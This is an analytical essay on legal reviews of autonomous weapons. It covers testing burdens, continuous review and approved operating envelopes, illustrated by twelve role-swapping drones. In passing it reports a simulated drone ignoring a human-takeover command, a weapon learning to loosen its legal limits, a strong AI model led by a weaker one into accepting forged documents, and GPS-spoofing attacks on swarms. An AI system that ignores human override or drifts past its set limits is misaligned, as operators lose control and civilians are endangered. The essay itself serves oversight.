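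Boulanin wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet found a reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomy. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) now sets out procedures for testing autonomous systems in realistic operations, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. But *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the department's developmental testing office, describes the methods as "still emerging" and says comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

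### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a reviewer wants evidence that fewer than 1% of missions end with a strike on the wrong object. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the probability of *n* successful missions in a row would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A run of 299 successes would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were 1% or higher, so it shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Testers who want to allow for one failure need to plan for 473 missions.

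The twelve drones can divide four roles among themselves in 455 ways, so testing each mix in 299 missions takes 455 × 299 = 136,045 missions. Adding four kinds of terrain, four of weather and four of enemy action multiplies the total by 64, to 8,706,880. The computer that Chambers and colleagues used ran 45 simulated flights an hour. At that rate, the smaller total would take about four months and the larger one about 22 years. More computers would shorten this, but twelve drones take longer to simulate than one. Live trials at ten a day would take 37 years even for the smaller total.

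Even 136,045 missions, 299 for each of the 455 mixes, would leave some doubt. If every mix failed 1% of the time, about 23 of them would still get through their 299 missions without a failure, by luck. For 95% confidence in all 455 mixes at once, a cautious tester would run 908 missions for each, or 413,140 altogether.

The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent, meaning that one mission's result does not make the same result more likely in the next. Missions flown on one afternoon over the same field share light and wind conditions, so 299 of them provide less evidence than 299 spread over a year.

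The law sets neither the 1% limit nor the 95% confidence level. Boulanin notes that a test might show that a weapon recognizes lawful targets 30, 80 or 100% of the time, and that whether this is good enough depends on the weapon's effects, its targets and where it will operate. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable in an empty desert but far too high in a town.

Armed forces may also want an answer quickly. In October 2026, a British company and an American one combined an uncrewed boat with underwater drones. The boat launched the drones in simulated attacks on surface targets. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) reports that the companies integrated, tested and demonstrated the combination within 48 hours. At 45 simulated runs an hour, testers could complete 2,160 runs in that time, enough for seven of the 455 mixes.

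### When results carry over

Testers need far fewer missions if results from one mix apply to others. For example, they could sort the 455 mixes into four classes by the quality of the target data and run 299 missions in each, or 1,196 in all. This works only if the mixes in a class fail for the same reasons and at similar rates. The engineers would have to justify the classes by explaining what causes failures, because a class that looks sensible might still contain an unreliable mix.

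Drawing mixes at random and running 299 missions in all takes even fewer missions, but it measures only the average failure rate. Four mixes that failed every time would raise that average by less than one percentage point, and the chance that 299 random draws would never include a given mix is about 52%. Simulations by Chambers and colleagues show that a low average can be misleading. Only 77 of the 11,160 flights (0.7%) ended in an apparent failure. Yet when the researchers commanded the drone, within a second of the start of takeoff, to hand control to a human pilot, it ignored the command in all 20 runs. The developers had not known that the command worked reliably only after the flight controller had entered a later mode.

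Recent experiments suggest that test results can still hold after a group loses members, if its training prepared it for this. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained software for simulated drones that collect data from ground sensors. Software trained with teams of one to eight drones completed about 99.6% of its missions, whether or not drones failed during them. Software trained only with teams of five did much worse as more drones failed. Making drones fail during training brought no consistent benefit, so practice with different team sizes seems to have been enough.

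The researchers ran 2,000 simulated missions for each setting but trained each version of the software only once, so another training run might have given different results. The drones were identical and had perfect communications. Failed drones disappeared from the simulation, so it did not test the harder problem of a drone that stays in the air and reports wrong positions.

Other training methods carry over less well. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026) describes tests of simulated teams of 3 to 18 drones across 24 conditions. Two methods that trained the drones in a detailed physics simulation performed much worse as teams approached 18 drones, partly because the drones kept crashing into one another during training. A method that trained them in a simpler simulation, with corrections based on flights by single drones, lost only a little performance. *Post-Training Policy Replication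 for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) reports a test in which behavior learned in a team of four was copied to every member of a team of five. The five scored 3.6% less than a team trained from scratch. The score measures how well the team did its task, so a lawyer could not use it to tell whether a similar loss in a weapon would mean slower work or wrong targets.

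Results are more mixed when a group gains an unfamiliar member. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) studied simulated teams in which observers spot targets for drones to chase. This arrangement is close to a sensor-to-weapon chain. When one member was replaced with software trained by another method, the average score rose only slightly, from 125 to 129. But the standard deviations were about 142 and 154, so the test could have missed a moderate decline. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents that always won with familiar partners could lose every game with new ones.

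A shared language seems to help agents work with partners they did not train with. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers mixed members of separately trained teams and ran 25,000 simulated hunts with each kind of mixture. Success fell clearly among agents that had invented their own signals, but only moderately among those that had learned a fixed language for reporting where the prey was.

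An agreed training method can have a similar effect. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 players of a cooperative game using 22 versions of the same method. Players from different versions scored 4.85 together, while separately trained players from the same version scored 4.89. However, the researchers had first discarded half the versions because their players did badly even with familiar partners. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated cars also did about as well with strangers as with familiar partners.

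For a British search drone joining a Norwegian group, these experiments support testing each drone against a common message format and then testing a sample of mixed groups. They do not justify assuming that any two drones will work well together just because they can exchange messages. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) covers 96,000 episodes with unfamiliar partners and reports that some agents' results depended on how developers had produced their training partners, so a reviewer would want to know how each country trained its software.

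### Covering pairs and triples

Testers of complicated software often try every pair of settings instead of every combination. Suppose each of the twelve drones can take any of four roles, and terrain, weather and enemy action have four settings each. These fifteen factors have 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. A standard mathematical design called an orthogonal array includes every pair of settings in 64 missions. For example, drone 2 searches in fog in at least one mission, and in another it relays messages while drone 11 strikes. A larger array includes every triple in 256 missions.

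Running only 64 missions relies on the assumption that no failure requires more than two particular settings at once. Any four drones have 4^4 = 256 possible combinations of roles, so 64 missions can include at most a quarter of them. This matters little for some failures. The false confirmation caused by two relays repeating one sighting requires a search drone, two relays and a strike drone, but any drones can fill those roles, so many of the 64 missions would include them. If the fault arose only among four particular drones with older radios, the testers could easily miss it.

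Rare failures are also hard to detect. Each pair of settings occurs in only four of the 64 missions, so testers would probably miss a fault that appears 1% of the time. To see every pair at least 299 times, they would have to repeat the design 75 times, or 4,800 missions. That is still less than 4% of 136,045, even though the missions also cover terrain, weather and enemy action.

How often failures need three or more conditions at once depends on the system. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several software tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed more than one earlier result at once. The figure does not apply directly to drones, but it suggests that joint requirements are common in systems built from many parts.

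### Proving a rule for every mix

A proof can cover all 455 mixes without any test flights. Suppose engineers add a rule that no strike drone accepts target data from a drone with a camera rating below 6. They first show that the rule holds at launch. They then show that no permitted event, such as a loss, an arrival, a change of role or a new link, can break it. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of these events, however many drones remain. Drone 10, which has a camera rating of 5, could never supply target data to drone 11.

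The proof concerns ratings, so testers still have to establish that a camera rated 6 is good enough. If three types of camera in the group meet the standard, testing each type 299 times takes 897 trials. The proof also assumes that the drones run the software version the engineers analyzed, that every message correctly identifies its sender, and that ratings remain accurate, which may be untrue if mud covers a lens. A drawback of the rule is that the strike drones would have to wait or turn back if no acceptable camera survived.

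Chambers and colleagues consider formal proof practical at present for well-defined components but not for whole drone systems. A rule about which messages to accept is well defined, but a requirement that the camera never mistake a house for a trench is not, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of houses and trenches.

Spera's work points to another shortcut, for abilities that the group should never have. In his model, a new capability appears when all the capabilities it requires are present, and adding capabilities never removes any. So if all twelve drones together cannot locate a transmitter, no smaller selection of them can, and one calculation covers every possible loss of drones. This works only if the engineers have listed every way in which capabilities can combine, which the designers in the transmitter example failed to do. The shortcut also doesn't work for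 accuracy, because losing drone 2 can make the group's targeting worse.

Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for the Pentagon in which evidence supports explicit claims about an AI system. This format would suit a lawyer reviewing a collective, because she could see which claims rest on trials, which rest on a proof, and what assumptions each depends on.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

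Testing each drone separately cannot guarantee a safe group, though it would take only 3,588 trials (twelve sets of 299). Spera proved that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar theorem, based on pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system. These theorems show that such failures are possible, but finding out how common they are requires experiments.

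In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a strong AI model, Opus 5, delegated document searches to a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. One of the documents was a forgery. The strong model had resisted the forgery when working alone, but the combined system accepted false information about 20 of 180 facts, close to the weaker model's 22 of 180 when tested alone. The weak model's result was therefore a much better predictor of how the system would perform than the strong model's. Similarly, testers who know how poor drone 10's camera is, and that it can supply drone 11, can foresee the danger without flying the two together.

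Other failures appear only when parts interact. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems of several AI agents, includes cases in which truthful reports led a group to a false belief. It also cautions that the group does not necessarily cause every failure that occurs in it. For example, Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled during a US Navy test in July 2025 and that another, from a rival manufacturer, ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The stall was one boat's own failure, but the crash involved both. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) adds that human error played a part in such incidents. To separate these causes, testers need to run each part alone under the same conditions as the group.

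*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system in its operational configuration over many rounds of interaction, because group failures often need time to spread. This is a reason to test the twelve drones on long missions. If repeated sightings took twenty minutes to overload the radio network, 299 ten-minute missions would all succeed.

### Opacity, unrepresentative tests and hostile interference

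If engineers cannot explain how image-recognition software reaches its answers, they will struggle to justify applying test results from one mix to another. They may put two mixes in one class because both use the same camera over farmland, when the software is responding to the angle of the shadows. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that AI performance can deteriorate quickly after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Reviewers should therefore accept broad classes more readily for the bidding formula, which they can read, than for image-recognition software.

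Running many trials does not help if they take place in the wrong setting. Suppose the group fails in 0.5% of missions over farmland and 8% over towns. If 95% of the tests take place over farmland and the rest over towns, the average failure rate in testing is 0.875%, which meets the 1% standard. An army that conducts half its missions over farmland and half over towns will have a failure rate of 4.25%.

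Averages are even less useful against an enemy, who looks for the worst case instead of drawing one at random. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), search programs looked for ways to make drones in a simulated swarm collide using false satellite-navigation signals. Their average success rates ranged from 48.8% to 86.5%, depending on the program and the swarm's control method, and they succeeded more often against larger swarms. Ordinary flights might never have revealed these weaknesses. The results cover only two control methods in simulation, so they do not show that fielded swarms are equally vulnerable. Still, a reviewer who saw no adversarial tests would be missing important evidence.

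### The comparison with human units

Armies have always fought in untested combinations. If a platoon loses its sergeant and its best observer, the survivors reorganize without their government first running 299 trials of the new arrangement. It may therefore seem unfair to expect more of machines. Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, not soldiers, but this legal distinction does not explain why untested machines should worry anyone more than untested platoons.

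Soldiers can deal with situations their training did not cover. A gunner who receives a target from an unfamiliar observer can ask how sure the observer is about the house next door, and can hold fire if the answer is vague. When drone 11 receives a target from drone 10, it can do this only if engineers have programmed drone 10 to send an estimate of its error and drone 11 to hold fire if that error is too large.

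Machines may also make more uniform mistakes than people do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so testers cannot multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail at once. Soldiers trained at one school also share habits, but they are less likely to misread the same shadow in the same way. Identical drones are easier to test in one respect, because a result for one applies to all of them, and a simulated group can repeat the same mission thousands of times.

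The objection is a good reason not to require tests of all 455 mixes. Commanders accept human units because of common training, known procedures and limits on what each soldier may do, and reviewers can reasonably accept similar grounds for machines. Boulanin suggests asking whether automation improves on existing weapons, so reviewers could also compare human-directed units with drones directly. Testers might remove the best observer from a human-directed unit and the best camera from the drones, then count wrong targets. If the true error rates were 3% for the humans and 1% for the drones, about 770 trials of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

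## When a fielded system must be reviewed again

Test results apply to the version tested. After a weapon enters service, its owners may retrain the software, fit another camera or add new machines, and the approval may then rest on evidence about an earlier version. Lawyers agree that some changes require a new review, but disagree about how big the change has to be and whether a state must keep checking a weapon when nobody has reported a change.

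### The dispute over material change

Buchan treats an existing weapon as "new" under Article 36 only after a material change, which reviewers have to identify case by case. In his view, modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks is a material change, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not, because the drone works as before. He concludes that states do not have to review AI-enabled weapons continuously. The treaty's wording supports him, because it requires review during a weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption", and none of these stages extends past entry into service.

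Buchan also requires a new review when a state's legal obligations change. If a government joined a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, its lawyers would have to review the twelve drones again even if nobody had changed the code.

Reviewers applying his threshold have to account for small changes that add up. Suppose the drones' software mistakes 0.5% of tractors for tanks, and ten updates each raise that share by 0.2 percentage points. No single update looks material, but together they raise the share to 2.5%. Reviewers who compared each version only with the one before it might never order a new review. They can avoid this by comparing every version with the last one a lawyer approved, which is compatible with Buchan's test.

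Finding out whether a change is material is a harder problem. An engineer can usually tell from the drawings of an airframe but has to test a new version of learned software, and those tests produce much of the evidence that a new review would need anyway. A state that follows Buchan's rule therefore still has to monitor its weapons. Buchan could reply that monitoring is a job for engineers and that lawyers need to act only when the engineers find a material change.

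Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, goes further and extends the legal review of autonomous weapons from their inception through acquisition and into service. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Copeland, the Australian military lawyer, describes three stages of review. Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires, then determine before any combat use whether the weapon is lawful, and afterwards monitor whether it remains lawful in use. Buchan lists an article by Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders among the works that favor review throughout a weapon's life.

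The case for the Australian policy is that an autonomous weapon performs tasks governed by law, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and may perform them differently after a year in service. Sanders and Copeland (2020) had already argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the traditional method could not determine whether such weapons were lawful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly criticize regulation in general, saying governments designed it for weapons that follow fixed rules and do not adapt.

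The main objection is that Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If lawyers can always review a weapon again later, a hurried ministry may field it before anyone understands it. Copeland's scheme largely avoids this danger because legality is still decided before combat, and monitoring supplements that decision. Australia has also kept a threshold for weapons in general, with internal Department of Defence rules requiring a legal review of any "new or materially modified" weapon before it enters service.

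The British rule has the lowest threshold. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. The ministry lists data links, target acquisition equipment and software that processes target data among the things that need review, and says new uses of existing equipment may need it too. The advantage is that a project manager doesn't have to judge whether a change is material before calling a lawyer.

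Taken literally, the rule could require more reviews than the lawyers can handle. In 2016 the British office had three lawyers, and two had to sign each review. If twenty systems each received a weekly software update that changed what the system could do, the office would face 1,040 reviews and 2,080 signatures a year. Each lawyer would have to sign about three reviews every working day, in addition to reviewing new weapons.

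The office can reduce this load by screening items first. When its lawyers decide that an item needs no review, they record the decision in a "non-review" and consider whether the item changes the performance of any other equipment enough to require a review of that equipment. A new radio might need no review itself but still lead to a review of the drones that use it. This screening brings the British approach close to Buchan's, because lawyers look briefly at many changes and fully review only those that matter. The written record also lets an investigator find out later who decided that an update was harmless and why.

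### Four changes to the twelve drones

Buchan discusses only the lighter drone, and none of these positions was written for machines that swap roles. Most answers in this table are therefore inferences from the wording.

| Change | Buchan: material change | UK: change in use or capability | Australia: review during service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter airframe | Usually no review | Review if range or another capability changes | Record it and watch the results |
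| Retrained target classifier | Review if its errors change significantly | Review | Test before release, then monitor |
| New type of member | Review if it adds a sensor, weapon or link that matters | Review | Test before release, then monitor |
| Role swap in flight | No review if the approved software allows it | Unclear | Log it and examine it afterwards |

Buchan's example of the lighter airframe is sound for a single drone but less simple for a group. In the earlier bidding example, a headwind made drone 10 lose the search role to drone 5, which had a better camera. Suppose a lighter airframe saves enough battery power to raise drone 10's chance of arriving in that wind from 0.6 to 0.8. Its bid rises to 3.0, it wins the role, and drone 11 receives less accurate target data. A reviewer of the group would therefore have to check whether any change to a drone alters the bidding.

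Retraining the classifier, the software that identifies objects, raises the opposite problem, because the drones keep the same purpose but make different errors. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute and written by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium. The enemy puts tires on its tanks, autonomous weapons no longer recognize them, and engineers have to update the software, perhaps within hours.

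Suppose the old classifier mistook one tractor in 200 for a tank. The new one recognizes the disguised tanks, but because it now associates large tires with tanks, it mistakes one tractor in 20. The update has made the weapon useful again, but also ten times as likely to mistake a tractor for a tank. A lawyer should treat that change as material, even if the engineers changed only a few lines of code. Under US Army rules, a modification invalidates the earlier legal opinion if it substantially changes a system's intended use or anticipated effects, and a tenfold rise in these errors would seem to meet that test. McKee and Colclough nevertheless want the Army to define when retraining requires a new review, so its present rules are evidently unclear on this point.

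Engineers could at least screen the update by applying the earlier standard of 299 successes in a row to recorded images of tractors, which might take minutes. The check would not replace flights, but it would probably have caught an error rate of one in 20.

Adding a thirteenth drone of a type already in the group changes little. A new type of search drone, however, adds four direct sensor-to-weapon chains, because each of the four strike drones can take targets from it. If another drone can relay the data, the number of relayed chains rises from 440 to 528. Reviewers would need to test the new camera, the delay in its messages and the effect of its reports on the rule that three sightings confirm a target, but they would not have to repeat the whole review. All three positions lead to some form of review here, though Buchan's would allow an exception if the new type performed the same functions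 equally well.

In the fourth case, drone 10 switches from strike to search. If the approved system is the group and its software, nobody has modified the weapon. The British rule is harder to apply. The use of drone 10 has changed, but if the "system" is the whole group, swapping roles is part of its ordinary use. Requiring a new review at every swap would make the group unusable, and the ministry wrote its rule with procurement in mind. The more sensible reading is that a swap needs no new review if the approval covers it, and is otherwise unreviewed use. That reading gives the commander little help if an unapproved swap happens while drone 11 is approaching a target.

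### Lessons from cyber weapons

Lawyers have already had to review weapons that change often. Vestner and Borgesano explain in their Lieber Institute post on war algorithms that forces usually tailor a cyber tool to a specific target and may have to modify it frequently, so lawyers may need to review it repeatedly, even during hostilities. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' study of how international law applies to cyber operations, significant changes require a new review, but minor changes that do not affect the tool's operational effects do not. Vestner and Borgesano suggest applying the same standard to AI, but admit that it is hard to distinguish significant changes from minor ones.

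The standard suits retrained software because it concerns the effects of a change rather than the number of lines changed. A programmer might rewrite half the code that draws the operator's map without changing where any munition lands, or change one number in the bidding formula and alter who supplies the targets.

Cyber practice also shows how to involve lawyers more closely in operations. Germany connects its reviews of cyber means with operational planning and with the duty to take precautions in attack. Buchan reports that most of the Tallinn experts thought advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. A theater lawyer could advise on a classifier update in the same way if engineers supplied the test results.

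Reviews of cyber tools offer a model for updates between missions but not for role swaps during them. When a team adapts a cyber tool for its next target, a person decides to make the change, and a lawyer can examine the result before anyone uses it. The twelve drones reassign their roles after launch without anyone making that decision.

### Weapons that learn in service

Most military software learns during development or between missions, when engineers feed it new data and release a new version. A weapon could also keep learning in flight. Reviewers would then lose their best chance to intervene, which is when a new version is released.

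An increase in legal risk is a better trigger for a new review than learning alone, because some learning only helps the weapon do an approved job better. A drone that attacks trucks might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one, for example. If it instead learned that attacking closer to houses raised its hit rate, it would still be attacking trucks, but with more danger to civilians. The legal scholar William Boothby would accept learning that makes a weapon better at recognizing civilians, but not learning that lets it loosen the limits its operators set to comply with the law.

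Repeated reviews can keep a learning weapon within the law only if each review covers how the weapon behaves now and anything it might reasonably learn before the next review. If lawyers review the weapon once a month, engineers must limit how far its software can change in a month. Otherwise, troops might use the weapon for three weeks in a way that no reviewer has considered, and lawyers would discover this only at the next review. A weapon that learns faster needs either tighter limits or more frequent reviews.

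Testing takes more work when a collective learns. If each of the twelve drones learned from its own flights, the army would soon have twelve different classifiers, each needing its own tests. Engineers could avoid this by switching off learning in flight, pooling the recordings after each mission and retraining one classifier for all the drones. The drones would adapt more slowly, but testers would have only one version to examine.

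Civilian regulators face a similar difficulty. The European Union's AI Act, which excludes purely military systems, distinguishes changes that were "foreseen or planned" when the product was first assessed from those that were not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Commission has not said how this distinction applies to a system that drifts within known limits along an unpredictable path. A weapons reviewer who approved "a classifier that will keep learning" would likewise have foreseen that it would change but not what it would become, and such limited foresight is a poor reason to skip the next review.

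### How continuous review would run

In continuous review, reviewers keep collecting evidence after approval and reassess the system's legality on set dates or after specified events, without a lawyer having to watch every flight.

Reviewers would need an exact record of what they approved. For the twelve drones, the record would list the software version, camera type and warhead type on each aircraft, the bidding formula, and which drones may supply targets to which others. Reviewers could not detect a replacement of drone 2's camera from a record that listed only "twelve drones, version 4".

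They would also need logs from operations showing which drone supplied each target, how accurate its position was, whether roles changed beforehand and what the munition hit. The hardest to establish is what the munition hit, because a strike drone destroys itself and its software may have recorded a tractor as a tank. Engineers would have to check the log against other evidence, such as video from a second drone or reports from the ground.

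Suppose the reviewers relied on tests showing that fewer than 1% of missions ended with a strike on the wrong object. After 400 missions, investigators have confirmed nine such strikes. If the true rate were 1%, they would expect four, and the chance of nine or more would be about 2%. This is a good reason to look again, though it doesn't prove that the weapon has changed. Running this check every week would produce more false alarms than running it once, so engineers should set the alarm level based on the number of checks they plan to run.

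The reviewers should settle in advance what starts a new review. Reasonable triggers would include:

- a new classifier, bidding formula, camera or type of drone;
- a strike on the wrong object, or an error rate above the one in the review;
- a move to terrain that the tests did not cover, or a new form of enemy deception;
- a change in the law that binds the state.

Writing the triggers down matters because monitoring does not start a review by itself. In the European example, the AI Act requires monitoring and also requires reassessment after a substantial change, but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, no standard or guidance explicitly links detecting serious drift to reassessment. In an army, an engineer might likewise notice that drone 10 has begun to misread shadows and report it to the manufacturer but not to the legal office.

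A named officer must receive the alarm, decide what to do, and have the power to suspend use without first persuading the commander who wants to fly the next mission. Suspension can be limited to one drone or one function. If only drone 10's data has become unreliable, the officer could bar it from supplying targets but still let it relay messages.

### A register tied to the legal review

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for such records. It proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register AI systems and connect each one to a legally responsible person or organization. Its section on defense recommends registering each autonomous system together with the state of its AI model, and tying the weapons review to that registered state.

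Software could detect changes to a fielded model using a digest, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. At set verification events, the system checks whether the model still matches the register. If it finds an unauthorized learning update, the design allows the weapon's authority to operate to be withdrawn or narrowed. In a swarm, each member gets its authority from the group, so withdrawing the group's authority also withdraws each member's.

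The register would also name an Accountable Officer. Australian defense policy, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, requires an identifiable officer to answer for each AI-enabled function and requires the forces to document every transfer of that responsibility. AULA would permanently record the officer and each transfer, along with the version of the rules in force and a digest of the data behind each recorded decision. An investigator could then establish which version of the classifier picked a target and who was responsible for it at the time.

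A digest is good at detecting change, but someone would still have to decide whether the change was material, because even correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would alter the digest completely. A model that learned in flight would stop matching the register almost at once. Blycha and colleagues partly address this with another measure, which compares the system's conduct with the pattern defined in its governing instruments, but engineers would have to specify that pattern well.

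A larger gap is that a register of software and model states would not detect recombination. When drone 10 replaces drone 2, every file on every drone may stay the same. The register would then show a match, although drone 11 now attacks with data that is five times less accurate. To be useful for a collective, the register would have to include the permitted links between drones, and the log would have to record the links they used. AULA is also still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions and leave AULA's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

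### Advisers inside defense companies

Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO countries place advisers inside defense companies, so that review begins before the army receives an update. They argue that when review begins only once software is ready for deployment, officials are already far behind the technology, and any defect they find forces the company to rework every version it has built on the faulty one.

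An engineer could add a minimum camera rating to the bidding formula in an afternoon if an adviser noticed in the first draft that it was missing. If a reviewer noticed eight versions later, the company might have to retest everything that depended on the formula. The adviser could also warn the company that an update meant to find disguised tanks needed tests on tractors.

Companies would still be free not to consult the advisers, however. Sari and Evans, in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that much of this technology now comes from industry, which has no duty to ensure that its products comply with the law of armed conflict. Buyers have more leverage over companies than advisers do, and an Australian initiative called Lawful by Design tries to use it. According to Australian Defence Magazine, the initiative helps companies treat legal requirements as part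 of the design and tries to persuade defense purchasers to demand evidence of compliance from bidders. If governments adopted such a requirement, companies would have a reason to consult the advisers.

The purchase contract still matters after delivery. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in their Lieber Institute post on military AI, compare buying some AI systems to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing the product. The supplier may also hold most of the performance data, and commercial secrecy can prevent the state from seeing it. If an army bought the twelve drones without securing access to later test results or notice of every update, it might have to negotiate for them during a war.

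### Who would do the work

Cost is the strongest practical argument against reviewing everything continuously. Boulanin notes that these assessments require significant technical and financial resources, and suggests that states share good practice to reduce the cost of testing. Allies flying the same drones could share recordings of tractors and disguised tanks even if each made its own legal decision. Much of the routine work could also be automated, leaving lawyers to review the versions that failed a check or did something new.

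The staffing problem is harder to solve with automation. McKee and Colclough call the US Army's central legal office a single point of failure for reviews of modified weapons, because it cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews and theater-level staff approve changes to a basic system that the central office has already reviewed. They also propose a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort requests. Britain already allows oral advice when a need is urgent, followed by a formal review.

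Moving decisions closer to the front makes them somewhat less independent. A theater lawyer knows what the enemy is currently doing, but serves a command that wants its drones back in service. An adviser inside a company may hesitate to conclude that a change she recommended has made the weapon unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* compares governments' statements on reviewing autonomous weapons, and independence and modifications that require a new review are among the themes it identifies. States negotiating over autonomous weapons have since drafted a clause on such modifications.

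In a workable division of duties, the central office would conduct the initial review and choose the tests that every update must pass. A theater lawyer could release updates that passed all the tests but would have to send the rest back. The company's adviser could help prepare the evidence but should not sign the opinion. The British office has some of this independence because it sits outside the army, navy and air force chains of command, and a second lawyer checks each review. Dividing the work this way would still require engineers in the theater, and few armies have many to spare.

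### Days, not seconds

With such a system in place, engineers might respond to the disguised tanks by retraining the classifier overnight and running it on recorded images by early morning, and a lawyer could decide by noon. That would be fast enough for an enemy who changes tactics every few days.

If screening misses a fault, monitoring takes longer to reveal it. Suppose an update causes the group to strike the wrong object on 3% of missions, and it flies ten missions a day. The chance of at least one wrong strike is 26% on the first day and 88% within a week. Even if investigators recognized every error at once, the army should expect about two wrong strikes in that week. Continuous review would limit how long the fault lasted, but people might die before it was corrected.

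A role swap leaves no time even for a fast review. In the earlier example, drone 11 was 20 seconds from the trench when the enemy shot down drone 2, so a four-hour legal review would finish long after the flight ended. An order to suspend use would have to reach the drone within those 20 seconds, and could not if the enemy was jamming the radio. AULA's onboard checks work without a radio link, but they can only apply limits set before launch. Drone 11 must therefore take off with the lawyer's decision on whether it may accept a target from drone 10 already in its software.

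## Approving limits in advance instead of every configuration

Lawyers cannot write a separate decision for every configuration the twelve drones might form, but they can approve a set of limits and require the drones to stay inside them. The operating envelope is the set of configurations, environments and actions that the approval covers. The drones may swap roles within this envelope without a new review, but they must stop, turn back or ask a person when they reach its edge.

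### From conditions on use to an envelope

States already approve weapons with limits attached (employment conditions), as the ICRC's 2006 guide recommends. Australia's guide, as Buchan quotes it, allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

Buchan's armed vehicle, which is reliable only at low speed and in good conditions, shows why instructions to a commander are not always enough. A commander can keep the vehicle in its garage on a foggy day, but it sets its own speed once it is moving, so an instruction to use it slowly achieves little unless engineers also limit the motor. Buchan quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli, who says that reviewers may have to insist on "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". Drones that reorganize themselves in seconds also need limits built into them. For example, it would take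 a block in the software, rather than an instruction to a commander, to stop drone 11 from accepting drone 10's data in the last 400 meters of its flight.

A condition can also permit unforeseen cases that an envelope would forbid. The condition "no strikes within 200 meters of a hospital" leaves everything else permitted, including a link between drones 10 and 11 that no reviewer thought about. An envelope permits only what it describes, so a link outside it stays forbidden until someone reviews it.

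Article 36 can accommodate this approach because it requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so reviewers already sort circumstances into groups. They would still need good reason to believe that the drones could operate lawfully throughout the envelope, including in configurations nobody had tested.

People using the weapon also have to know its limits. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting, whose report Buchan quotes, wanted users and their legal advisers to understand the operating conditions, command arrangements and threats reviewers had considered. They thought this would help users recognize when they needed a new review and when ordinary legal advice was enough.

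### Who has proposed limits for weapons

The ICRC gives the clearest legal argument for approving limits in advance. It says commanders must assess every possible strike before launch, which they can do only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings reduce the number of possible outcomes. It wants a treaty to limit the types of target, the duration, scale and area of operations, and the situations of use. States are negotiating over their own draft limits on scale and self-modification. The ICRC's proposed limits do not mention which machines may supply targets to which others.

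Armed forces already impose several of these limits. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep civilians out, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that can circle for up to nine hours, attacks enemy radars within an area its operators choose. Before launch, the operators know the area, how long the munition can fly and the type of target, but not which radar it will hit.

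SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly concludes that the people legally responsible for using an autonomous weapon must be able to foresee and limit its behavior and effects. It notes that states disagree about whether unpredictability should itself be a reason to ban a design. An envelope could make some unpredictable designs acceptable by excluding the situations where they are unpredictable.

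In 2018 the Pentagon recommended that the most demanding adaptive systems use a software architecture that could "constrain the system to a set of allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors". Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi reported in 2021 that support was growing for another version of this idea, in which the state certifies a learning system for a limited set of scenarios, acknowledges that others may arise, and then monitors the system in use.

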